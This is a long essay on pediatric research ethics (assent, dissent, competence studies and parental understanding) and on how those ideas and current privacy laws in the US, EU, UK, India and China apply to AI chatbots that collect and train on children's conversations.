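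The most common justification for assent is respect for a child's developing autonomy. If adults' choices deserve respect because adults can govern themselves, then a child who can partly do so deserves a corresponding say. Sibley and colleagues reject this. They argue that a choice is either autonomous or not, and that if a child's choice is autonomous, the researcher should seek the child's consent rather than assent. They also doubt that "partial respect" means anything when adults can overrule the child. Their view seems too strict. A nine-year-old may not understand how a trial assigns treatments at random but still understand what it is like to lie in a scanner for an hour, so he can judge one part of the decision well and another poorly.

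Asking for a child's assent may also spare the child distress. Sibley and colleagues cite studies in which children felt distressed and angry when adults left them out of decisions about their treatment, and less anxious when adults included them. This is a reason to talk to a frightened child, but it doesn't require adults to consult a child who is content and would rather do something else.

Sibley and colleagues offer two justifications for involving the child. The first is that a child learns to make decisions by taking part in them while adults still protect him from his mistakes. But teaching him this is mainly the parents' responsibility, so if it were the only justification, a researcher could let the parents decide whether to involve the child at all. Most researchers would feel they owed something to the child directly, so the second justification is the child's moral worth. He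 is a person and the study will happen to him. Talking to him about it recognizes both facts, whatever his abilities, so on this account asking him matters more than what he answers.

That explains why a researcher should talk to a six-year-old, but not why the child's refusal should stop anything. Sibley and colleagues concede that parents strongly committed to a study might keep trying to persuade a child who has refused. A child who realizes that the adults asked for his opinion and then pressed him until he changed it may not feel valued.

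### Fourteen, or seven, or never

In 2003, the bioethicists David Wendler and Seema Shah proposed treating a child's agreement and a child's refusal separately. They based the requirement of assent on autonomy, so researchers should need a child's agreement only when he can understand the study well enough to make the decision his own. On the evidence then available, they put that threshold at about age 14, twice the age that many boards use. They based respect for dissent on the duty not to harm. Forcing a child through a procedure he is resisting hurts him whether or not he understands its purpose, so they argued that his objection should count at any age in research without direct benefit. Wendler went further in *Assent in paediatric research*, where he argued that researchers should respect sustained dissent in every study, even one that offers an important treatment available nowhere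 else. Under that rule, the ten-year-old with the failing liver could keep himself out of the trial by continuing to refuse.

The proposal would protect a two-year-old who resists a needle more than Subpart D does, but it would protect a quiet ten-year-old less. Researchers could enroll the ten-year-old with his parents' permission unless he objected, and children that age often go along with what doctors and researchers seem to expect. Critics called this passive resignation and wanted to keep requiring assent from younger children. Priscilla Alderson and Jonathan Montgomery had gone further than these critics. *Child's assent in research* recounts that they wanted researchers to begin every discussion by presuming that the child is competent, so adults would have to show that he is not.

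Paul Baines, a doctor in pediatric intensive care, called assent "incoherent and wrong" in a 2011 article. *Dissent about assent in paediatric research*, a commentary on the article, reports that he found existing descriptions of assent inadequate and contradictory. The central problem is that a child who is competent to decide should give consent, and it is hard to see what agreement is worth from a child who is not. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* raises the same problem and notes that guidelines variously define assent as affirmative agreement, knowing agreement and mere acquiescence.

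Sibley, Sheehan and Pollard replied in *Assent is not consent* that Baines had treated assent as a failed version of consent, when it is a way of engaging with a child about the research. This view answers the charge that assent is incoherent, but it makes assent weaker than the regulations do.

Wendler and Shah's distinction suggests a better reply. A person needs competence to give up a protection, but not to keep it. A child who refuses a study that cannot help him loses nothing, even if his refusal is mistaken. A mistaken agreement might harm him considerably, so his agreement is not enough without a parent's permission and a board's approval. Neither the child nor the parent can therefore authorize the research alone, but either can stop it. Many of the parents and children interviewed in Malawi for *How should assent to research be sought in low income settings?* also thought that the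 child should not take part if either one objected. The reply also explains why the American exception covers only research with an important direct benefit, since a child who mistakenly refuses such research could die.

### When a company benefits and the child grows up

Ramsey, McCormick and the others were writing about medicine, so what their accounts imply for AI companies is inference.

Reusing children's chats for training is closest to research without direct benefit, because a child gains almost nothing from the effect of his own chats on a model. Under Ramsey's argument, a parent therefore could not permit it even if it were harmless. McCormick's argument would not help the company much, because a duty to help protect health is not a duty to improve someone's product, though it might cover a project to teach models to recognize suicidal children. The harm threshold and Ross's model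 are more permissive, since parents routinely accept small risks to their children for convenience. Ross's bar on exploitation could still apply to a company that profits while the child gets nothing. Pointing to the child's access to the chatbot is a weak defense wherever users can opt out of training and keep the service, as they can with ChatGPT.

Memory and profiling are harder to classify because the same record can serve the child or the company. Even Ramsey might let a parent consent to an AI tutor recording which fractions a girl got wrong, but his objection would apply if the company used that record to sell her things.

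Feinberg's right to an open future bears on the effects of parental consent that last into adulthood. A user who turns 18 can decide what happens to a transcript if the company can still delete it, but she has no choice about a model that has already been trained on her messages or a profile that has passed to another business. For most people this loss may be small, since an old conversation about homework won't rule out a career, but it is permanent, and her parents could usually have waited for her to decide. The *Grimes* majority worried that children harmed in research might sue in their own names once they came of age, and that conflicts of interest grow when research becomes commercial. However, its ruling concerned health risks in research and does not directly address chat logs.

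The reasoning that supports a child's veto should make it easy to honor his refusal to have his conversations used for training, since he loses nothing by refusing. But unlike a toddler who objects to a needle he can see and feel, a child doesn't notice when a company adds his conversations to a training set, so he can't object unless someone tells him.

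## Do children and parents understand what they agree to?

Telling a child that a company wants to train on his conversations helps him only if he understands. Psychologists have tested children's understanding of such choices for more than forty years, mostly with decisions about medical treatment and research. Children did better in these tests than most legal age limits imply, but an adult had first explained the choice to them.

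Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell published the best-known early experiment in 1982. They gave four imaginary cases, involving diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bedwetting, to 96 healthy people, 24 each at the ages of 9, 14, 18 and 21. The participants chose a treatment in each case and explained why. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and gave weaker reasons, but they tended to choose the same treatments. However, the experiment did not test how participants would decide about their own treatment. Two decades later, Wendler and Shah argued that researchers should start requiring assent at 14.

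### Interviews with 161 patients

In *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (2015), Hein, Troost and colleagues studied 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who had a real decision to make, because each was eligible for one of 13 medical studies. They enrolled the patients at Dutch hospitals between 2012 and 2014 and gave each one the MacCAT-CR, a structured interview that American researchers had designed to assess whether adults are competent to consent to research.

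In a 15- to 20-minute interview, the interviewer explains the study piece by piece and asks questions that test four abilities. In the asthma trial with the inactive inhaler, a boy would show understanding by saying that half the children will get an inhaler with no drug in it, and appreciation by realizing that he might be one of them. He would show reasoning by comparing joining the trial with staying on his usual medicine alone. Finally, he would have to express a choice. In *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2012) described how they adapted the interview for children. They simplified the language, replaced text cards with pictures, and asked what the child's parents and friends would think of the decision.

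*Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) reports that the MacCAT-CR interview accurately classified children's competence when compared with expert judgment. The researchers used expert judgment as their reference standard because no test can settle whether a child is competent. Under their plan, the investigator held an ordinary consent conversation with the family on video and recorded an opinion of the child's competence. Two experts from child psychiatry, child psychology or medical ethics then watched the video and judged the child independently. Experts also rated the MacCAT-CR interviews, and a child counted as competent if at least two of three raters thought so.

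On the interview, 100 children were competent and 61 were not. Competence was unlikely in children younger than 9.6 years and probable in those older than 11.2. These cutoffs are statistical compromises. The upper one has a specificity of 90 percent, so about one in ten of the children the raters found incompetent was older than 11.2. Some later papers, including *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* (2017) by Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues, add a single crossover point of 10.4 years, but a child of that age could easily be competent or not.

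Age explained more than half of the variation in the raters' judgments, and intelligence explained another 13 percent. Children with long experience of illness did no better than others, which surprised the researchers. After controlling for age and intelligence, the researchers also found no clear effect from the complexity or risk of the study a child was considering. They suggest that a good explanation may make up for complexity. The finding on risk is weaker, because only 16 children were considering a study in the highest risk category.

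Many of the children were also willing to refuse. Sixty-four wanted to join the study they were offered, 62 did not and 34 were undecided. This is some evidence that children don't simply go along with doctors, at least when someone asks them directly.

Competence is harder to judge than the precise cutoffs suggest. In *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* (2015), Hein, Troost and colleagues used a related version of the interview with 17 children who were deciding whether to have a genetic test for heart disease. The age cutoffs were 10.0 and 11.8 years. The three people who judged each child's ordinary consent conversation all agreed in only eight cases. Sixteen of the children were competent according to the interview, compared with 12 according to the reference standard.

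Critics object that the interview tests how well people reason and neglects their emotions and values. The philosopher Louis Charland argued that a psychiatric disorder can distort what a patient values. Someone with anorexia, for example, may understand that starvation can kill her and still care more about being thin. Paul Appelbaum, who helped design the interview, replied that someone should first show that assessing emotional capacity is feasible.

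A related problem is that children's values are still changing. A 12-year-old may explain clearly why she doesn't care who reads her messages, then care very much at 16. Hein and colleagues expected their experts to have noticed immature values, but conceded that if the experts missed them, the study counted too many children as competent. Such values would be easy to miss, since a child can sincerely hold a value that she later drops. Hein and colleagues recommend that children give consent from the age of 12, but would also require a parent's consent.

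### Better explanations

Researchers have tried several ways of making studies easier for children to follow. In *Helping Them Decide*, Weisleder (2020) reviewed five of them. Researchers can tailor the conversation to the child's maturity and circumstances, speak to the child without the parents, or use a comic book, a cartoon video or a multimedia presentation. The paper also covers a two-step procedure for deciding when a review board may waive assent, but this does little to help children understand a study.

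Some of the best evidence is for the separate conversations. In an asthma trial, researchers randomly assigned children from 64 families to learn about the study with or without their parents. Children who learned about it alone asked more questions and remembered more, partly because no parent took over the conversation. The multimedia presentation, which let children open video clips as they went along, helped them understand two medical scans better than a standard assent form did. The evidence for the comic book is weaker. Most of the 20 children who read it rated it "excellent" or "very good", but they could have enjoyed it without understanding the study.

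A video can show a child the room where he will have a scan and the machine he will lie under, but showing him what a company does with a transcript is much harder.

### What children think an AI does with their words

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, asked 106 children in grades 3 to 8 to solve visual puzzles and then explain whether an AI could solve them too. About a third thought it could because it was smart or a robot. Slightly more said AI finds patterns in data, and the rest said it follows rules or information that people supply. The first kind of explanation disappeared after sixth grade, although the study included only eight eighth graders.

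The children who mentioned data knew part of what they would need to understand training reuse. In an earlier session with eight children, a 10-year-old boy said that AI "will learn from his and other people's answers". But the researchers were studying ideas about reasoning. A child can know that AI learns from examples without suspecting that their own conversations may be used as examples.

Younger children already expect an AI to remember them, and they test whether it does. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed talking versions of their own toys. Of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analyzed, 36 tested the toy's memory, often by asking it to say their name. One child named the toy and came back the next day to check whether it remembered the name. When a toy didn't behave as a child expected, it had usually forgotten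 something or contradicted its own identity. These children wanted the toy to remember more, so they had little reason to ask where it stored information such as their names.

When something goes wrong, children may blame the toy rather than the company. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight children aged 6 to 11 played with AI toys made by the company Curio and then finished comic strips about them. In one strip, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the trash, while a girl wanted it to apologize and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another strip, a toy forgets the child's friends and offers a longer memory for $4.99 a month. One girl tried to haggle with the toy over the price. The researchers got their conversation logs from Curio's app, which recorded what the children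 said as they played. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are.

Children's ideas of trust may also mislead them. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied 115 young people aged 8 to 18 who built their own chatbots. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds made chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because they did what they were built to do. Students aged 14 and over were more likely to connect trust with openness about a chatbot's limits. By the younger group's standard, a chatbot that a company built to collect children's secrets could be trustworthy. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a study of a chatbot designed for schoolchildren, about half the pupils were willing to confide in the chatbot.

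Teenagers know more about technology, but some cannot see why anyone would want their information. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), one participant asked about medical data, "Who would really care to look at it?" Others worried that an AI would pass sensitive information to their parents. Both reactions make sense if privacy means keeping things from people you know. A parent who finds a message about sex or drugs can react that evening, but the teenager may never find out that a company used the same message.

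Broader research finds the same gap. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, found that young people may share sensitive information believing the conversation is private, and that families often do not know what AI systems collect, keep, delete or share. For *Children's Data Lives*, Revealing Reality, a British research company, followed 30 children aged 9 to 17 over time. The children sometimes acted as though they cared about privacy but rarely thought about their data rights. The company's *How data shapes children's digital lives* adds that when the children joined a platform or clicked "accept", they were thinking about what was cool and what their friends used.

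### Parents' understanding

Parents are supposed to supply the understanding that a child lacks, but many struggle to understand a study even when a doctor explains it. For a 2004 article in *JAMA*, Kodish, Eder and colleagues observed consent conversations for childhood leukemia trials. In most of them, the doctor explained that the child's treatment would be chosen at random. Half of the 137 parents interviewed afterwards had not understood this. The parents had only recently learned that their child had cancer, which would make any explanation hard to take in.

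Parents can also overestimate what their child has understood. In the Dutch study of 161 patients, Hein and colleagues asked parents whether their child could make a well-considered decision about joining. Parents said yes for more than half of the children whom the raters found incompetent. A service that asks parents to confirm that their child understands its terms would therefore get unreliable answers.

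A parent who sets up a chatbot account can usually consult only a privacy policy, not a doctor, and few people read those policies carefully. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Parents may read more closely than these students did, although they also have less time.

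The decision is hard even for a parent who has read the policy. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had examined them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. To work out how long a company will keep her daughter's messages, a parent therefore needs to know her daughter's settings and whether a reviewer has seen the messages. She would probably find the settings hard to understand too. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a British study in which adult chatbot users had trouble understanding privacy features and their effects.

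The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), surveyed 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in 2026, and 91 percent of the parents said they used monitoring controls or tools. According to Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online*, 41 percent of the children said they had tried to avoid these controls, and nearly half said this was easy. In separate interviews, the regulator found a boy who was sharing his precise location with 141 vendors and 71 advertising partners without really understanding what he had done. A parent could limit his screen time and check his messages every evening without discovering this.

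### When parents help children get around the rules

Some parents help their children avoid the checks that are meant to protect them. The US children's privacy law was supposed to let parents make decisions about their children's data, but Facebook barred children under 13, largely to avoid having to get parental consent. In 2011, danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 about Facebook. More than half of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account. Most of those parents had known about it when the child signed up, and most of the parents who knew had helped the child lie about their age to join.

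Some parents still help their children get around age checks. Euronews (2026) reported a survey in which 26 percent of parents had allowed a child to bypass the checks and 17 percent had actively helped. The figure may be higher in the British regulator's survey, where 31 percent of parents said they had helped a child get around an age limit, according to the news site DIGIT. However, Research Live gives 31 percent as the share of children who had bypassed checks. The wording of such questions matters, because a parent who enters a false birth date and a parent who lets the child do it may both say that they allowed it.

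Parents sometimes help children with technology for reasons other than avoiding a rule. The UK government's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* found that 43 percent of children who used a VPN, which hides a user's location, had one that their parents paid for. Only 22 percent of child VPN users said they used one specifically to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Many of the parents who paid may have wanted their children to be safer online.

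Parents in the survey that Euronews reported said they bypassed age checks when they felt confident that the content suited their child. A parent who has watched a game may know this better than the company does. But if a false age leads the company to believe that a 10-year-old is 18, it has no reason to ask for his parents' permission or to apply any special rules for children's data. His parents may have made a sensible decision about the game without realizing that it also affected how the company handles his data.

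### A calm decision and an absorbing chat

Psychologists distinguish "cold" decisions, which people make calmly, from "hot" ones, which they make when excited or feeling strong emotion. Hein and colleagues point out that decisions about joining research are usually cold. Someone explains the study more than once, and the child has time to think and talk to their parents. The cutoffs of 9.6 and 11.2 years describe what children can do under those conditions.

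The difference matters most in adolescence. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues explain that the brain's reward system becomes especially responsive in these years, while the system that restrains impulses and plans ahead continues to mature into early adulthood. They describe Elsa, a girl with diabetes who at 10 understood her insulin pump so well that her parents only supervised from a distance. At 12 she started secondary school, hid her illness from her friends and often took the pump off. At visits to the pediatrician she was friendly and promised to do better, but at 14 she ended up in intensive care. Elsa could probably have passed a competence interview at any of those visits. She still understood her diabetes, but at school she cared more about what her friends would think.

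A chatbot can create a similar gap between what a child knows and what he does. Adults and teenagers may both find it easier to confide in something that listens patiently and never seems shocked. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a study that was not specific to minors, users were very open with their AI companions, partly because the companions remembered everything and did not judge them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on such companions, users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief toward it. Telling a child that he is talking to a machine may therefore do little to change how he behaves with it.

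Children can also have trouble ending an interaction. When a boy in the Curio study told his toy to "go to bed", it kept talking because the command it recognized was "go to sleep". He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A researcher who ignored a child's request to stop would violate the child's right to withdraw.

The larger difference is that a patient decides about a procedure that someone has described, while a child in a chat decides with each message what to reveal, often without realizing it. Even a child who is competent to make an agreement may not follow it while chatting. A girl may agree with her mother at breakfast never to tell the chatbot about the family, then tell it everything that night after her parents fight.

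None of these studies interviewed children calmly about a chatbot and then observed what the same children told it, so how far competence drops in a chat is unknown. Many chats are calm, and a question about fractions reveals very little. The problem is greater for what a child discloses than for settings he can choose in advance. If someone explained training reuse to a 12-year-old as carefully as the Dutch researchers explained their trials, he might well make a sensible choice about whether to allow it. It would be much harder for him to judge the value of messages he has not yet written, especially those he will write when upset.

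## What do privacy laws require of AI services that children use?

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires many commercial websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law through a rule. Congress had websites in mind, but the rule defines personal information broadly enough to cover much of what a child tells a chatbot. The definition includes voice recordings and IP addresses, as well as any information about the child or her parents that a company collects from her and combines with an identifier of this kind. A child's message that her parents are separating therefore counts once the company stores it with her email address. It is less clear whether the definition covers what the company infers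 from the message.

### Which services have to ask

The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, published in the eCFR, covers commercial services directed to children and any other commercial service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at its subject matter, characters, music and advertising, and at evidence of who uses it. A talking stuffed toy is clearly directed to children. A story-writing app with cartoon characters that also attracts adults may have what the rule calls a mixed audience. Its operator can ask visitors their age and apply the rule only to those who say they are under 13, as long as the question doesn't encourage a false answer.

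The company behind a general-purpose chatbot has to get a parent's consent only if it actually knows that the user is a child. A birth date entered at sign-up gives it that knowledge. If a girl mentions her fourth-grade teacher in a conversation that no employee reads, it is less clear whether the company knows she is a child. The standard also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out how old their users are.

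During the latest revision of the COPPA rule, some commenters wanted operators of mixed-audience services to do more than accept the age a visitor gives. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) declined to require this because it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits and burdens. A child can therefore lose COPPA's protections on such a service by entering a false birth date.

### How a parent gives permission and takes it back

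Suppose a 10-year-old girl signs up for an AI tutor made for schoolchildren. The company may take her name and her mother's email address, but only to ask the mother for permission. It must then tell the mother what it wants to collect from her daughter, how it will use the information and who else might receive it. If the mother does not reply within a reasonable time, her silence counts as refusal, as it does in research, and the company must delete the contact details.

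The notice goes to the mother. The rule does not require the company to explain anything to the girl or ask whether she agrees.

The company must also make a reasonable effort to confirm that the person consenting is the girl's parent, which makes the consent "verifiable". The mother can sign and return a form, make a payment with a card that reports each transaction to the account holder, speak to trained staff by phone or video, or answer questions that a 12-year-old in her household could not. The company can also check her government ID against a database, or compare her photo ID with a picture of her face. If the company does not disclose children's information to others, it can get consent by email or text message, as long as it takes a further step, such as sending a second message to confirm.

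These methods check who is answering, not what the parent has understood. Some are unreliable even for identity, since a boy who has borrowed his mother's phone can answer both texts. Many parents in the leukemia study were confused even after talking to a doctor, and COPPA does not require a conversation. Reserving the easiest methods for companies that keep the data to themselves makes sense if the main danger is that strangers will get it, but less sense for a chatbot, because the company's own record may be the most sensitive thing about the service.

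The rule has several exceptions to prior consent, and most cover little more than a name, contact details or a device identifier. One exception, which matters for voice assistants and AI toys, lets a company collect a recording of a child's voice without asking a parent if the company collects nothing else, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A toy that tells a joke on request could qualify, but not if it remembers the child's name the next day.

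A parent who has consented can later ask to see the information the company has collected from the child, refuse further use of it and order the company to delete it. The company may then end the child's access to the service, whereas research participants can withdraw without penalty. COPPA also prohibits companies from requiring a child to disclose more information than is reasonably needed to take part in a game or other activity.

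COPPA gives only the parent the right to see the information a service collects from a child, including anything the child has said about the parent. A review board can waive parental permission for research with abused children, but COPPA has no comparable waiver. Its exception for protecting a child's safety lets a company collect names and contact details before asking for parental consent, but the company must still make reasonable efforts to notify a parent.

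### What changed in 2025

The commissioners adopted the latest amendments unanimously in January 2025, and the agency published them on April 22. They took effect that June, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them.

Companies must now get separate parental consent before they disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A father can let an AI tutor collect his son's messages without letting the company pass them to advertisers. A toy company that sends a child's words to another company's language model does not need the extra consent if the other company uses them only to run the toy. If the other company also uses the words for its own purposes, it becomes a third party. The FTC has said that disclosure to train AI is not integral to a service, so it requires separate consent.

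The separate choice covers only disclosure to others. A company can still ask for a single consent to all its own uses of the messages, such as answering the child, remembering him and improving its product. COPPA has nothing like the component analysis that review boards use, so a parent who wants the tutor for her son may have to accept the other uses too.

The amendments also bar companies from keeping a child's information longer than they reasonably need it for the specific purpose they collected it for. Companies must publish a written policy that gives their business reason for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. Some AI developers keep users' chats indefinitely, but a company cannot do this with the chats of a child it knows to be under 13, even if a parent is willing to allow it. However, the rule sets no maximum period, so a company with a broad enough purpose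 might justify keeping the chats for years.

The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates. Recordings of a child's voice were already covered. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software uses to recognize a speaker, and a toy might use one to tell two sisters apart. The FTC also added text messages to the approved ways of getting consent. It dropped a proposal to limit the use of push notifications to draw children back to an app without a parent's consent. It also postponed new rules on when a school may authorize a service on parents' behalf, so its older guidance still applies to AI tutors in classrooms.

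### Ages 13 to 17

A girl loses all these protections when she turns 13. If she opens a chatbot account the next day, COPPA doesn't require the company to notify her parents, get anyone's permission, limit how long it keeps her messages or delete them on request. If she already had an account, the rule doesn't require the company to ask her whether the arrangement her parents made should continue.

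COPPA covers only children under 13, so it did not protect the teenagers on Character.AI. If a 14-year-old told one of its characters about self-harm, COPPA gave neither him nor his parents any say over who received the transcript. The FTC can still act against a company that deceives teenagers or treats them unfairly, and some states have their own privacy laws for minors, but neither creates a national rule on consent.

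COPPA does not give teenagers the decision it gives parents of younger children, and it does not require services to explain anything to them. Given the Dutch findings on competence, many 13-year-olds could probably decide sensibly. A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would extend privacy protections to teenagers. *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), an article by the compliance software company Clym, described the bill in August as still under debate in Congress. Lawmakers have also proposed bills aimed at AI services, including the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act.

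### Europe and the limits of Article 8

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of all ages, and Article 8 adds a rule for children who use online services. If a child is under 16, a parent must give consent or authorize the child's consent. Each country may lower this age to as young as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13.

Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent as its legal basis, according to a guide to children's data by the law firm Bird & Bird. The company must then make reasonable efforts, in proportion to the risks, to verify that a parent agreed. But the GDPR also lets companies use personal data on other grounds, such as to perform a contract or to pursue a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. A company may never have to ask a parent under Article 8 if it convinces a regulator that remembering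 conversations is necessary to the service it promised. A company that relies on its legitimate interests should give heavy weight to children's interests, but it makes the initial judgment itself. Using messages about health, religion or sexuality is subject to stricter rules and often requires explicit consent.

EU lawmakers are now revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's proposal would not change Article 8, but it would make personal data easier to use for training AI. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the states rejected a narrower definition of personal data and included provisions on the legal ground and safeguards for AI training.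 The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing regulation remained in force.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and set the age in Article 8 at 13. Its Children's Code covers online services that anyone under 18 is likely to use, even if the company did not design them for children. The Information Commissioner's Office began to apply the code's 15 standards in full in September 2021. Privacy settings must be high by default, and profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason. The company must explain how it uses data in language that suits the child's age, including short explanations when a particular use begins. If a parent can monitor the child, the service must show the child an obvious sign when this is happening. In 2025, Parliament also added to data protection law a duty to consider children's need for greater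 protection.

### India and China

India set the highest age threshold: its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it processes the personal data of anyone under 18. The implementing rules, published in November 2025, require the company to check that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult, but this check does not prove that the adult is the child's parent. The rules gave companies 18 months to prepare, so these duties are due to apply from May 2027.

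The Indian act also prohibits tracking children, monitoring their behavior and directing targeted advertising at them. Parents cannot waive these prohibitions, but the rules exempt some activities, such as tracking by schools for education or safety. The government may lower the age for a company whose handling of children's data it finds "verifiably safe", so a company that wanted to deal directly with 16-year-olds would have a reason to let officials examine its practices first.

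China has gone furthest in writing rules for AI companions. Its data protection law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's separate consent to process it. On July 15, 2026, the government added measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a chatbot that acts as a friend. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures do not cover customer service, question answering or educational tools that lack such interaction.

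A company needs a guardian's consent before it offers a human-like service to a child under 14. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, even with parental approval. It must identify minors and give them a restricted mode with time limits, and it must let guardians see a summary of the child's use, receive safety alerts and block particular characters. It also needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. Because all personal information about a child under 14 counts as sensitive, the measures seem to require this separate consent for training on any such child's chats.

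An earlier draft of China's rules came closer to the model used in pediatric research, where both parent and child agree. Under the draft, a company collecting data from a 16-year-old in minor mode would have needed separate consent from both the teenager and a guardian, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft also let guardians request the deletion of a minor's past conversations. The final text, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a guardian's consent only for children under 14 and lets users copy or delete past chats.

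The age limits lead to odd results for a 15-year-old who wants to confide in a chatbot. In the US, COPPA does not cover her, and in the UK she can agree to the use of her data herself. In Germany she needs a parent's consent if the company relies on consent to use her data, and in India she will need it whatever the company's reason. In China she can use a chatbot that acts as a friend but not one that acts as a romantic partner.

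### The laws against the six safeguards

| Safeguard | US: COPPA | EU: GDPR | UK: GDPR and Children's Code | India: 2023 act | China: data law and 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior independent review | None | The company assesses high-risk uses and consults the regulator if it cannot reduce the risk | As in the EU, but the code expects an assessment from every covered service | None; companies the government designates must assess risks yearly | The company files a safety assessment before launching a human-like service |
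| Parental permission | Under 13 | Under an age between 13 and 16, if the company relies on consent | Under 13, if the company relies on consent | Under 18 | Under 14 |
| Assent | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the child must get a suitable explanation | Not required | Not required |
| Respect for dissent | No duty | A child can object to some uses | A child can object to some uses | No duty | A human-like service must stop when the user asks to leave |
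| Withdrawal | A parent can stop further use and order deletion | Parent or child can withdraw consent and request deletion | As in the EU | A parent can withdraw consent | A user can delete past chats |
| Re-consent at adulthood | None | None, but a child who reaches the age in Article 8 can withdraw the parent's consent | As in the EU | None | None |

All five systems have some form of parental permission, and none requires a young child's agreement to the use of her data. Article 8 allows for assent, because a parent may authorize the child's consent instead of consenting for her, but a company can comply without consulting the child.

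The UK comes closest to requiring a child's assent. Its Children's Code requires roughly the first two of the American Academy of Pediatrics' four elements of assent, both of which involve explaining things to the child. A British 10-year-old should have the chance to learn that a chatbot remembers what he types, but his parent may be able to agree for him even if he dislikes the idea.

In China, a company must accept a user's spoken request to stop and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there, which is a modest form of respect for dissent. The boy whose toy kept talking after he told it to "go to bed" would have a reasonable complaint under this rule. But leaving a conversation does not stop the company from using the data it has already collected.

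Privacy laws require re-consent almost as rarely as they require assent. Under European regulators' guidance on consent, a parent's agreement remains valid after the child reaches the age in Article 8 of the GDPR unless the child acts, though the company should tell her that she can withdraw it. The GDPR also gives people a right to have data erased if an online service collected it when they were children. Both rights help a young adult who remembers the account and knows whom to ask, but she has to act first, whereas in research the researchers start re-consent.

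### Who examines the service first?

Several of these laws do part of a review board's job by prohibiting some practices even if a parent would consent. A Chinese company may not ask a father to approve a virtual girlfriend for his 15-year-old son, much as a researcher may not ask a father to volunteer his healthy son for a lumbar puncture. India's ban on behavioral monitoring and COPPA's ban on indefinite data retention also take decisions away from parents. But lawmakers have to write prohibitions in advance and in general terms, while a review board can examine a particular study and identify its specific problems.

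Under the EU's GDPR, a company must assess the risks of its own service before it starts a high-risk use of personal data, and it must consult the regulator only if it cannot bring a high risk down. A company that decides its safeguards are adequate can therefore proceed without consulting the regulator, which then finds out about problems after children have used the product. The companion chatbot Replika had been available for years when Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, partly because of the risks to minors. The authority fined the developer €5 million two years later.

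China requires more before launch. The company must assess a human-like service's safety, including its handling of training data and its protections for minors, and file the report with the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again after major changes or when the service reaches one million registered users. App stores must check that the company has completed the assessment before they list the app. According to Latham & Watkins, the regulator reviews the written reports annually and conducts on-site inspections where necessary. The measures do not require the company to wait for approval.

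Another set of Chinese rules, issued in March 2026, works more like research ethics oversight. Organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must also review certain high-risk work that affects people's behavior, emotions or health. A companion chatbot for children could plausibly fall into that category. A committee inside the company is less independent than a review board should be, though many American hospitals also run the boards that review their own research.

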